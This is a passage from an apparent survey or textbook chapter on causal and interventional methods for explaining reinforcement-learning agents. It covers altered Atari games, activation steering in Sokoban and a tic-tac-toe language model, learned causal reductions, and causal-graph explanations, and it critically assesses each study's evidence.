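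The map therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which makes it poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. But the test measured the map, not the agent's moves, so it doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels. The agent might aim only at tunnels on one side, since a network doesn't have to treat left and right alike. A complete mirror image would also need to reverse the ball's horizontal velocity. Otherwise, a ball that was moving towards the tunnel would now be moving away from it.

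Atrey and colleagues also tested a composite variable in Amidar, the distance between the player and an enemy. Nearby enemies had seemed more salient to people watching, but moving enemies closer or further away had no detectable effect on how salient they were. However, the experiment may have been too noisy to detect an effect of the size seen in ordinary play. For one enemy, the estimated effect was −0.011 per unit of distance in the experiment and −0.008 in ordinary play, but only the second estimate was statistically significant. Changing the displayed score gave a clearer result. The agent earned less reward, but the highlighting on the score stayed almost the same.

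### Nearly finished tunnels, launch angles and shields

Tosch and colleagues tested the tunnel claim by examining the behavior of one agent, trained with PPO for 50 million steps. For each of Breakout's 108 bricks, they removed the other five bricks in its column, so that clearing the remaining brick would complete a tunnel. An agent that aims for tunnels should clear that brick quickly in any column, and about as quickly on the left as on the right.

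The median time to clear the brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent cleared bricks very quickly in one column near the centre, and a little more slowly in the column to its left and in parts of the upper left. The remaining bricks took about the same time as each other. Tosch and colleagues watched the agent play and saw it send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

Two comparisons would make this result easier to interpret. Measuring how long the same agent takes to clear each brick from a full wall would show whether the gap makes any difference. Timing Target, the scripted agent that aims at columns, would show how fast a player that aims can be. The best-known claims about tunnels concern agents trained on the original Atari game, so results from a Toybox agent can't refute them directly.

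Another test changed the ball's launch angle, a composite of its horizontal and vertical velocity. At speed v and angle θ, these components are v cos θ and v sin θ. Tosch and colleagues tried 72 angles, 5° apart. The agent coped with most of them, including some it had probably never met in training, though its scores varied widely.

The agent scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no agent could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. When the ball started out vertically, the agent sometimes kept hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle, so the ball went straight up and down the middle of the board and the agent made no progress. This failure was more revealing, because a person would soon have tried hitting the ball off-centre.

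In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent would spend more time under a shield if it was the only one left. They tested all three realisations of "one shield left", along with games that had every shield or none, and recorded how many steps the agent spent at each horizontal position. Its preferred positions didn't seem to change in any of the tests.

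This suggests that the agent wasn't using the shields for cover, but it may not have needed to. Tosch and colleagues note that even random actions do fairly well in their version of the game. An agent trained in a version where cover matters more might behave differently.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In the tunnel and shield tests, a feature that people expected to matter had little effect. In Pong, agents relied on something nobody had suspected.

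*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that must base every action on a list of named quantities. A program first extracts the objects on the screen and their positions. Hand-written functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses the results to choose an action. The relations are composite variables with a getter, which computes their values, but no setter to change them. Anyone can follow the tree to see which relations led to a particular move. In a skiing game, for example, an agent turned right because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

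In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. In frames sampled from 100,000 frames of play, the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The distances to the opponent's paddle and to the ball are therefore nearly equal in ordinary play. An agent can win using either, and recordings of ordinary play would hardly show which one it uses.

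To separate the two, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in a version where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both SCoBots and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. The problem hadn't shown up in saliency maps, which highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays sensibly. Delfosse and colleagues then trained new SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These could play both versions, so hiding the opponent hadn't made the game too hard.

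An invisible opponent makes the screen look unusual, which could disrupt a network. A second version avoids this by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes making such changes without the games' source code, by overwriting the emulated console's memory at every step. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, but only one of them moves the paddle when edited, because an edit to the other is lost at the next step.

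They also trained new agents on each altered game and had a few people play it, which gives two standards of comparison. All the agents here used PPO:

| Change | Agent trained on the original: original, altered | Agent trained on the altered game: altered | People: original, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0, −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4, 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
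| Space Invaders: no shields | 724, 496 | 1,181 | 640, 726 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838, 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the original agent went from winning comfortably to losing badly. The newly trained agent scored 18.1, which shows that the altered game is no harder to learn. People played both versions poorly, but the change didn't make them worse.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys eliminates those points, and even the agent trained on the altered game scored 0. The original agent's score of 0 therefore shows that it never learned to climb, not that removing the monkeys confused it.

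The evidence also doesn't show whether the deep networks in Pong rely on the opponent alone or on both the ball and the opponent, because an agent that used both might fail when the two stopped moving together. A more specific test would keep the ball's path fixed, put the opponent's paddle at several heights, and check whether the agent's paddle followed. This test is less necessary for the SCoBots, because researchers can read their decision trees directly.

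### Altered Atari games in 2025

By 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues used some of them to test six deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on 17 games. They trained or collected agents that had played only the original games, and kept each agent's network fixed during the tests. The table shows average scores before and after some of the changes to the games, excluding the best and worst quarter of games. DQN is the deep Q-network, and IMPALA is another widely used algorithm.

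| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: whole wall red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

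Agents can evidently depend on features in ways that a person would not guess. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The DQN agent no longer got across at all when the cars were stopped, even though this should make crossing trivial. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by three pixels, a change that many people wouldn't notice, reduced the DQN agent's score by 89%.

The two Breakout changes show that the effect of a colour variable depends on which objects it covers. Painting the wall red made little difference to the DQN and PPO agents, but painting the ball and paddle red ruined their play. PPO's network receives the screen in greyscale, so a new colour reaches it only as a different shade of grey. The agent may have learned to respond to objects of a particular brightness, or the ball may have become too faint to detect. Testing several brighter and darker shades would help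 distinguish these explanations.

IMPALA's agents did much better in these examples, but they still lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people. SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20%. New colours had little effect on SCoBots and other agents that receive lists of objects instead of pixels, but changes to how a game works still lowered the scores of many of these agents. Giving an agent sensible composite variables as inputs doesn't ensure that it will use the right ones, as the Pong agents had already shown.

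Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online to check that the changes made the games easier. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of this improvement, but it can't explain why the agents got worse.

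### Changing activations instead of the game

The experiments so far changed the game or the picture, but experimenters can also intervene inside the agent. When a neural network processes a screen, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, from those of earlier layers. An experimenter can overwrite some activations and let the later layers continue with the new values, leaving the game unchanged.

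An interchange intervention takes the new values from another run of the same network. Choose two inputs, a receiver r and a donor d, and a place in the network. Let h(x) be the activations there when the network processes input x. The experimenter first runs the network on d and records h(d), then runs it on r but replaces h(r) with h(d). The result is

output(r; do(h = h(d))).

Suppose a network has learned to play exactly like StayAlive, and someone thinks one of its units holds the signed distance, ball.x − paddle.x. The receiver is the frame with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 104, where the agent moves left. The donor is a frame with the ball at 80 and the paddle at 60, where the distance is +20 and the agent moves right. If the unit holds the distance, copying its value from the donor into the receiver should make the agent move right.

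The test can distinguish the two hypotheses only if they predict different moves for the chosen donor. If the unit held only ball.x, the copied value would be 80, which is still to the left of the paddle at 104, so the agent would keep moving left. But with a donor where the ball is at 140 and the paddle at 120, both hypotheses would predict a move to the right.

An advantage of copied activations is that each one is within its usual range, because the network produced it. They may still form a combination with the receiver's other activations that the network has never produced.

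### Plans in Sokoban

An experimenter can also add a chosen vector to the activations instead of copying them from another run. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to find out whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game to plan with. Its network had three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

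Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts, which they defined for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

Both depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game. The game's state does not record this, so no setter could write them into the state.

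To read a concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the 32 activations g for a square and computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. These probes did much better than ones trained directly on the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out the answers. But a probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also used the probe's own vectors to change the activations:

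g := g + w_k

This pushes the network towards representing answer k for that square.

The experiment used 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. Each intervention added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The comparison runs used random vectors of about the same length.

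| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent takes the long path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box takes the long route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Arbitrarily disturbing the squares on the short path was apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The evidence for the concepts is therefore the gap between the success rates of the probe and random vectors, not the probe vectors' rate of 90% or more by itself.

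Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention by multiplying the vectors by a factor α. Interventions succeeded less often when α was too small or too large. A small α barely changes what the network represents, and a large one takes the activations outside their normal range. Adding direction vectors to more squares on the long route increased success when α was small but reduced it when α was large. Failure at one strength is therefore not good evidence that the network makes no use of a concept.

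A further experiment gives evidence that the vectors do more than disrupt the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent failed all of them without extra computation time. Some interventions, such as adding a vector that represented stepping into the corridor later, enabled it to solve levels of this kind. Disruption could plausibly make the agent take a detour, but it is unlikely to make it avoid blocking a corridor it needs.

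### Swapping boards in a language model

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used interchange interventions on a small language model that had learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Both boards in a pair had the same player to move, but each had a different single best move. They ran the model on one board and replaced one layer's activations with those from the other board, at the position in the text where the model gives its answer.

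| Activations copied | Result in 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| none | model plays the donor board's best move in 10 |
| from the paired board, layer 25 of 28 | model plays the donor board's best move in 66 |
| from the paired board, layers 13, 17 or 21 | no change in behaviour |
| from an unrelated board | that board's move carries over in 12 |

Without copying, the model chose the best move for the board it was given in 72 of the 100 cases. If it is about as accurate on the donor boards, even a perfect transfer would produce their best moves only about 72 times, so 66 is close to the maximum.

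It is less clear whether layer 25 holds a description of the board or a move the model has already chosen. If it held only a chosen move, one might expect a move from an unrelated board to carry over just as easily, but it usually didn't. However, some of those moves may have been impossible on the receiving board. A useful further test would use donor boards that share a best move but differ elsewhere.

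The interventions at earlier layers may have had no effect because Nagar and Tan changed the activations only at the answer position. The activations for the text describing the board still came from the receiver, so later layers could have read the original board from them. The result shows that the answer position doesn't yet determine the move at layer 21, but the model may well be using information about the board at other positions in that layer.

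Nagar and Tan also give a clear case of information that a probe can read but that doesn't control behaviour in the expected way. Their probes decoded whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. The model writes X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's moves as 10 to 18, so changing its representation of whose turn it is should have a visible effect on its output. But pushing the activations from "X to move" towards "O to move" never made the model switch number ranges, at any strength or in any of the six layers they tried.

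### What each kind of change can miss

Changing the game shows whether an agent's behaviour depends on a feature, regardless of how that influence passes through the network. To test whether the network has an internal quantity that drives behaviour, researchers change its activations. Either test can mislead when used alone, as the Pong example shows.

Suppose a Pong agent positions its paddle using the opponent's height. A researcher who studied only the agent's activations could train a probe to read the ball's height, and the probe would work very well in ordinary play because the two heights are almost always the same. Adding the probe's vector to the activations would probably move the agent's paddle too. The researcher would conclude that the network represents and uses the ball's height, when it actually uses the opponent's. Making the opponent stand still would expose the mistake.

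An agent's response to a change in the game is weak evidence of planning. If an experimenter adds a wall in Sokoban and the agent takes another route, the agent may have planned that route or may just have learned what works in each kind of layout. Bush and colleagues steered the agent without changing the board, so their result is much better evidence of a plan inside the network.

Both methods can miss a feature that has a backup. If an agent normally follows the ball but can also use the opponent, hiding the opponent might change nothing. Similarly, if two layers hold the same information, overwriting it in one may have no effect because later layers can get it from the other. The experimenter would need to change both features or both layers at once.

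A negative result from an intervention inside a network applies only to the layers, directions and strengths that the experimenter tried. Searching a network is harder than searching a game's variables because activations have no labels. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

The two methods work well together. In Pong, an experimenter could hold the opponent's paddle at a height of 60 while the ball goes to 120, and read the probe for the ball's height. A reading of 60 would mean the internal value follows the opponent's paddle. The experimenter could then push the activations until the probe reads 120. If the agent's paddle moves to 120, the network uses that value to aim its paddle, but takes it from the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

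## Learned high-level variables and causal models of agents

The experiments described so far began with a variable that a person had named, such as the height of the opponent's paddle. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead use a program to construct the high-level variable. Several other groups keep human-named variables but fit a causal model to them and intervene in that model, so nobody has to write code to set the variables in the game.

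### Learning a variable from small changes to actions

The method needs an agent whose actions are continuous numbers, such as the torque on a pendulum. At each time step t the agent chooses an action A_t, and the experimenter adds a small random number δA_t before the environment receives it. The agent then responds to the resulting state. This is a parametric intervention, because the executed action still depends on what the agent chose. Kekić and colleagues set the size of the shifts to the point where the agent's performance began to drop noticeably, so that the shifts affected the reward without making the agent's behaviour unrecognisable.

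The high-level model has two variables. Y is the outcome to explain, usually the total reward. Z is a single number that summarises all the states and actions in an episode, and the program has to learn how to compute it. The two are related by

Z = Z₀ + J

Y = αZ + W

where Z₀ and W are independent, normally distributed noise, J is the combined effect of the shifts on Z, and α is the effect of Z on the reward. The learned getter τ computes Z from the states and actions, and ω computes J from the shifts. Since the shifts can reach Y only through Z, the program has to put into Z whatever makes them matter.

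Training uses an approximate version of the consistency equation for causal abstractions. For each list of shifts i, the program compares the distribution of Y and Z in the episodes with the distribution that the simple model predicts:

loss = average over i of D(observed under i, predicted under ω(i))

Here D measures the mismatch in means, variances and covariance. Very different distributions can have the same values for all of these, so Kekić and colleagues add a penalty when Z is not normally distributed.

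To keep τ readable, they restrict it to a sum with one term for each variable at each time step:

τ(x) = Σⱼ Σₜ gⱼₜ(xⱼₜ)

Each g is a smooth curve built from bell-shaped bumps at fixed positions, and training sets the height of each bump. The pendulum experiment has three variables, 75 time steps and 128 bumps per curve, which gives 28,800 heights. One heatmap per variable displays them, with time on the horizontal axis and the variable's value on the vertical axis. The colour shows whether a value at a given time raises or lowers Z. A similar map for ω shows which shifts would help.

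Z is therefore a composite variable made up of nearly everything that happens in an episode. It has a getter but no setter, since the experimenter can only perturb the actions and measure how much Z changes. The advantage is that every state is reachable, because it comes from running the episode with slightly altered actions. But a person has to work out what Z means, and there may be no short name for it.

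The sum also limits which concepts the program can learn. It can express the signed distance ball.x − paddle.x, with one term for each position, but not the absolute distance. If |b − p| were equal to g(b) + h(p) for every ball position b and paddle position p, then g(0) + h(0) and g(1) + h(1) would both be 0, so the four terms would add up to 0. But g(0) + h(1) and g(1) + h(0) would both be 1, so the same four terms would also have to add up to 2, which is a contradiction.

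### When the learned variable is unique

If many different versions of Z fitted equally well, the heatmaps would be little use as explanations. Kekić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is only one. Write X for the states and actions together and R for the rewards. The theorem assumes that

X = f(X) + U + i

R = h(R, X) + U′

where f and h describe how the variables depend on one another, i is the list of shifts, and the noise terms U and U′ are independent. It also assumes that α is not zero and that the probability density of U has a Fourier transform that is never zero, as is true of a normal distribution. If some τ and ω then satisfy the consistency equation exactly for every possible i, τ is unique except for its scale and starting point.

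The proof assumes that two maps both work. If they have the same scale and starting point, they must predict the same average reward under every shift, so the average of their difference is always zero. Changing i shifts the center of the bell-shaped noise density. The average weights the difference by this density, so as a function of i it is a convolution. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, which must also be zero everywhere. Since the noise's factor in that product is never zero, the difference between the maps must be zero.

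The theorem doesn't cover the experiments on agents. It requires shifts to every state variable as well as every action, while the experiments shift only actions. It also requires noise in every variable, but a simulated pendulum moves without randomness once it has started. Finally, it requires trying every possible shift, which no experiment can do. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave a gap in the range, infinitely many maps can make the basic loss zero.

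The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an exact map exists. A second result gives a family of models for which one does. In these models, the noise is normal and the target depends linearly on X − f(X), the part of each variable that its causes don't predict. Few real rewards have this form. For example, a pendulum's reward depends on its position, regardless of how predictable that position was.

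To test the method on problems with known answers, Kekić and colleagues generated ten random models from this family, each with nine causes and one target. They used large neural networks for τ and ω, ten million lists of shifts, and 1,024 samples for each list. The loss fell almost to zero and both maps approached the correct ones, so the training procedure can find the correct maps when they exist. In smaller models, the bell-curve penalty helped mainly when the shifts were weak compared with the noise. Without the penalty, the distribution of the learned Z could have several peaks.

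### A pendulum and a table-tennis robot

In the pendulum task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to build momentum first. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as Y. They ran ten million episodes for each of two policies.

For policy A, the heatmaps showed that pendulums that started on the right and swung clockwise did better than those that started on the left and swung counterclockwise. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report average rewards of −28.01 from the right and −30.38 from the left in their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*. Since the physics is the same in both directions, the difference must come from the policy. The shifts to the torque can't change where a pendulum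 starts, so the method must have found this pattern in the ordinary variation between episodes. Relying on that variation is sound here because the starting position is random. An earlier version of the method with linear maps missed the pattern.

For policy B, the map for ω indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end of the 75 steps. The agent often failed to hold the pendulum upright, letting it tip over to the positive side and then applying positive torque, which sent it round in a full circle. More negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping. The linear version gave the same result.

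The third experiment used a simulated robot arm that returns table-tennis balls. Reward was higher when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and lower when the arm swung forward too early. The robot did worse with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. Of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner side, which fits the maps.

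Balls near the net may be hard for any robot, so the low reward on them may reflect the task more than the policy. The early swings are harder to interpret. The arm moves in response to the ball, so a difficult ball could cause both the early swing and the low reward. Sending the same ball several times and changing only the timing of the swing would show whether swinging early itself lowers the reward.

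Another problem is that episode length depends on the outcome. Episodes stop after about 90 to 100 steps if the racket hits the ball and after about 125 to 135 if it misses. To make them equally long, Kekić and colleagues filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros, so zeros between steps 100 and 125 usually mean that the robot hit the ball. A map that includes these steps could therefore encode the outcome as a cause. The published interpretation of the arm's movements concerns the time before contact, but training only on that period would be a useful check.

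Applying the method to Breakout would require some changes. A discrete action such as "move left" can't be shifted by a small amount, so Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers from which a policy computes its action probabilities. Images would also need a preliminary step that extracts usable variables. Because the target is reward, Z might explain why an agent scored badly without explaining any particular move.

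### Named variables and a hand-drawn graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) starts from variables that people already use. Its main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit and attack. The causal model has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. These counts are composite variables, but the method only reads their values and never sets them.

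A person draws the causal graph and labels each arrow with an action. For instance, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units only when the agent trains a unit. Regression then fits the equation for each arrow to play recorded during training. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from the action's first effect to the variables that bring reward, and reports the start and end of that chain.

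To explain why the agent didn't take another action, the method uses the equations to simulate the conditions in which that action would have been best, and compares them with the actual state. In one example, a person asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The agent has one supply depot in the actual state and three in the simulated one. The explanation is that the agent built the depot to increase its number of supply depots, so that it could eventually destroy more enemy units and buildings.

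The graph describes what each action does in the game, and the calculation doesn't use the agent's policy, so any agent that built a supply depot in that state would get the same explanation, even one replaying a memorised list of actions. The method explains what an action is good for, which may not be why the agent took it.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could at least predict the agent's actions, by choosing the action whose equation gave the largest difference from the current state. With the best of three regression methods, accuracy was 95% in StarCraft II, between 70% and 86% in four standard test problems, and 57% in a walking task, whose continuous actions the method handles poorly. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of always guessing the most common action.

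They also tested the explanations on 120 people, divided into four groups of 30. Each person watched clips of the agent, read explanations if their group received them, and predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| causal model | 10.90 |
| causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
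| variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| none | 8.53 |

People given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). People given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either group. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing from watching. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

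### When changing one feature changes another

In Madumal and colleagues' graph, actions are labels on arrows, so the graph can't show how much each feature influences the action. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) represents the action as a variable with arrows leading into it. It also includes arrows between features at the same moment. In its irrigation example, humidity affects the weight of the crop, and the agent uses both to decide how much to water.

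To measure a feature's importance, the method first works out the noise in the actual case by subtracting the model's predictions from the observed values. It then raises the feature by a small amount δ, keeps the noise fixed, and recomputes everything downstream:

importance = |new action − old action| / δ

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent sets the amount of water to 2 × humidity + 3 × weight, and that weight is 0.5 × humidity plus noise. If we raise humidity by 0.1 and hold weight fixed, watering rises by 0.2, so the importance of humidity is 2. If we let weight respond, it rises by 0.05 and adds another 0.15 to the watering, so the importance is 3.5. Similarly, rain can be important even if the agent doesn't measure it, because it changes features the agent does measure.

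Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring such links can create impossible states. The setter for a ball's direction of travel avoided this by changing velocity and direction together. Here the arrows in the causal model prevent impossible states, if someone has drawn them correctly.

Their example of a car approaching an obstacle shows how strongly the importance scores depend on the arrows in the causal graph. The car's state includes its distance from the start, X, and its distance to the end, D. The agent accelerates until D reaches a critical value and then brakes, without using X. (The printed rule has its inequality backwards and would make the car brake first.) Because the graph has an arrow from X to D, the method gives both variables the same peak importance, 0.502. Changing X while holding D fixed gives X an importance of zero.

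Both answers are right, but they answer different questions. The car's position X mattered in the sense that the car would have braked if it had been further along, but the policy uses only D. On a fixed route, X and D determine each other exactly, so recorded drives could not show which way the causal arrow between them should point. A model with the arrow reversed would fit just as well but give X no importance. An experiment that moves the end point could help, because it changes D without changing X.

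When an agent chooses among only a few actions, a small change to a variable often doesn't change its choice. In Blackjack, the formula above gave the player's hand total zero importance at most steps, although the total obviously matters. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure changes in the agent's expected future reward. This second measure can make a variable look important even when it doesn't affect the agent's action. For example, pests may reduce the expected harvest whatever the agent does, without affecting how much it waters.

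The method requires a known graph and usually assumes that each variable equals its predicted value plus noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong equations in the model would bias the importance scores, and suggest reporting each score's uncertainty.

### Graphs learned from recorded play

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, learn the graph as well as the equations. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. Its raw state has 27 features for each square, so experts replace it with counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. A program then tests each ordered pair of counts for an arrow:

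1. Fit a model that predicts the next change in one count from the current values of all the other counts. The model is a sum of many small decision trees.
2. Ask it how the prediction would differ if the other count in the pair were one standard deviation above its average instead of at its average, with the rest unchanged.
3. Repeat this for many recorded states, and draw an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are on the same side of zero.

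The result is a global graph of the agent's play. The same fitted models give a local graph for any single state, with a number on each arrow. In one state, the arrows between blue ranged units and blue heavy units were negative in both directions (−0.88 and −0.55), since making more of one leaves fewer resources for the other. The arrows from both to red heavy units were also negative.

These arrows come from recorded play. Zhang and colleagues treat them as causal because they assume that the variables include everything relevant, but unit counts omit the units' positions and health. If the agent tended to produce ranged units when its army was already well placed, the effect of the army's position would be attributed to the ranged units. In one game, Zhang and colleagues simulated making more blue heavy units, and a blue heavy unit later destroyed a red one. One game is weak evidence,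 especially without a matching run in which the agent made no extra units.

They tested the local models by predicting the agent's actions in four environments, against a linear model and a decision tree:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

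The program learned each graph in half a second or less, while two standard methods took between 0.8 and 23 seconds. But the accuracy figures provide little information about the strategic graphs. The tests used the environments' original features and the agent's actions, not the experts' unit counts, and they left out states in which the local model found no cause for the action. A graph can also predict well even if some of its arrows are wrong, as with the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

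Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system and predicted what would happen next in a game, with either the local graph or a display of earlier states and Shapley values. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of eight with the display. If each person answered one question under each condition, four people did better with the graph and none did worse. Four differences would all fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory. One player thought the loop between ranged and heavy units was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it was a trade-off.

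Zhang and colleagues say their graphs model the policy's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. This is fair, but the arrows between unit counts also reflect the rules of the game and the opponent's play.

### Modelling the agent's own calculation

Some agents do have reasoning that a causal model can copy. A planner, for example, computes the best action from an explicit list of states, rewards and transition probabilities. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) turn this calculation into a structural causal model. One version uses the features of the current state as possible causes of the action, and another uses the rewards, transition probabilities and values of future states. If a passenger asks why a self-driving car is waiting behind a truck, the second version can show whether the car would still wait if it expected the truck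 to stay put.

The framework also handles causes that have a backup. Suppose an agent moves left if the ball is on the left or an enemy is on the right, and both are true. Changing either fact alone makes no difference. Nashed and colleagues use a definition under which a fact can be a cause if changing it would matter after some other facts had changed too. Its responsibility is

1 / (1 + number of other facts that must change)

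Here the ball's position has a responsibility of ½. If the enemy weren't there, it would be 1.

An exact analysis requires considering a huge number of combinations, so Nashed and colleagues look for rules that generate many of the planner's numbers at once. In a grid where a robot sometimes slips sideways, one slip probability p determines every transition probability. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 1 − p and to each side with probability p/2. p is a convenient composite variable because each of its values has exactly one realisation and the setter can write the transition probabilities in any order.

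The value of a future state is a worse candidate for intervention. The planner calculates it from rewards, transition probabilities and the values of later states, so overwriting it without changing those inputs violates the equation that defines it. Nashed and colleagues therefore treat interventions on values as approximate. Their exact method covers planners that look a limited number of steps ahead, and they offer approximations for longer horizons and for neural networks.

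In a user study, people significantly preferred these causal explanations to ones from existing rule-of-thumb methods. Preference doesn't measure accuracy, but accuracy is easy to check for a small planner, because one can change a reward, rerun the planner and see what it does. A deep network trained on Breakout has no explicit list of rewards and probabilities inside it to edit.

### A card game with four layers

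da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games*, provide a test environment based on Magic: The Gathering, in which two players use cards to reduce each other's life total to zero. People designed its causal model by hand, apart from some learned weights, and gave it four layers. Resources such as mana, which pays for cards, affect the state of the board. The board and resources affect the strategic position, and six factors determine the probability of winning:

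P(win) = σ(w₁ × card advantage + w₂ × board pressure + … + w₆ × removal available)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the software learns the weights from game results. The other three factors are tempo, life buffer and threat density.

Several of these can't be set independently just by choosing a value for each, because they count the same cards. Card advantage is the number of cards a player has on the battlefield minus the opponent's number. Board pressure is the total power of the player's creatures minus that of the opponent's. Threat density is the share of the player's cards on the battlefield that are threats. Suppose a player has four lands and two threatening creatures with powers 3 and 2, and the opponent has five cards, including one creature with power 4:

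| Change to the battlefield | Card advantage | Board pressure | Threat density |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| remove the player's 3-power creature | 0 | −2 | 0.20 |
| raise that creature's power to 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| give the opponent a card that is neither a creature nor a source of mana | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Removing one creature changes all three factors, but the changes in the last two rows each affect only one. A setter could therefore vary card advantage or board pressure separately, within limits, if it were written to choose cards that keep the other factors fixed. Life totals don't overlap with the cards on the battlefield, so the life buffer is easy to set separately.

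Da Costa Cunha and colleagues compute the effects of interventions by re-evaluating the model's equations, without running the game. This oversimplifies those effects. In the model, raising card advantage by 2 changes the winning probability through that factor's weight and leaves board pressure unchanged, regardless of which cards might have produced the increase. The software learned the weight from games in which the factors usually rose and fell together.

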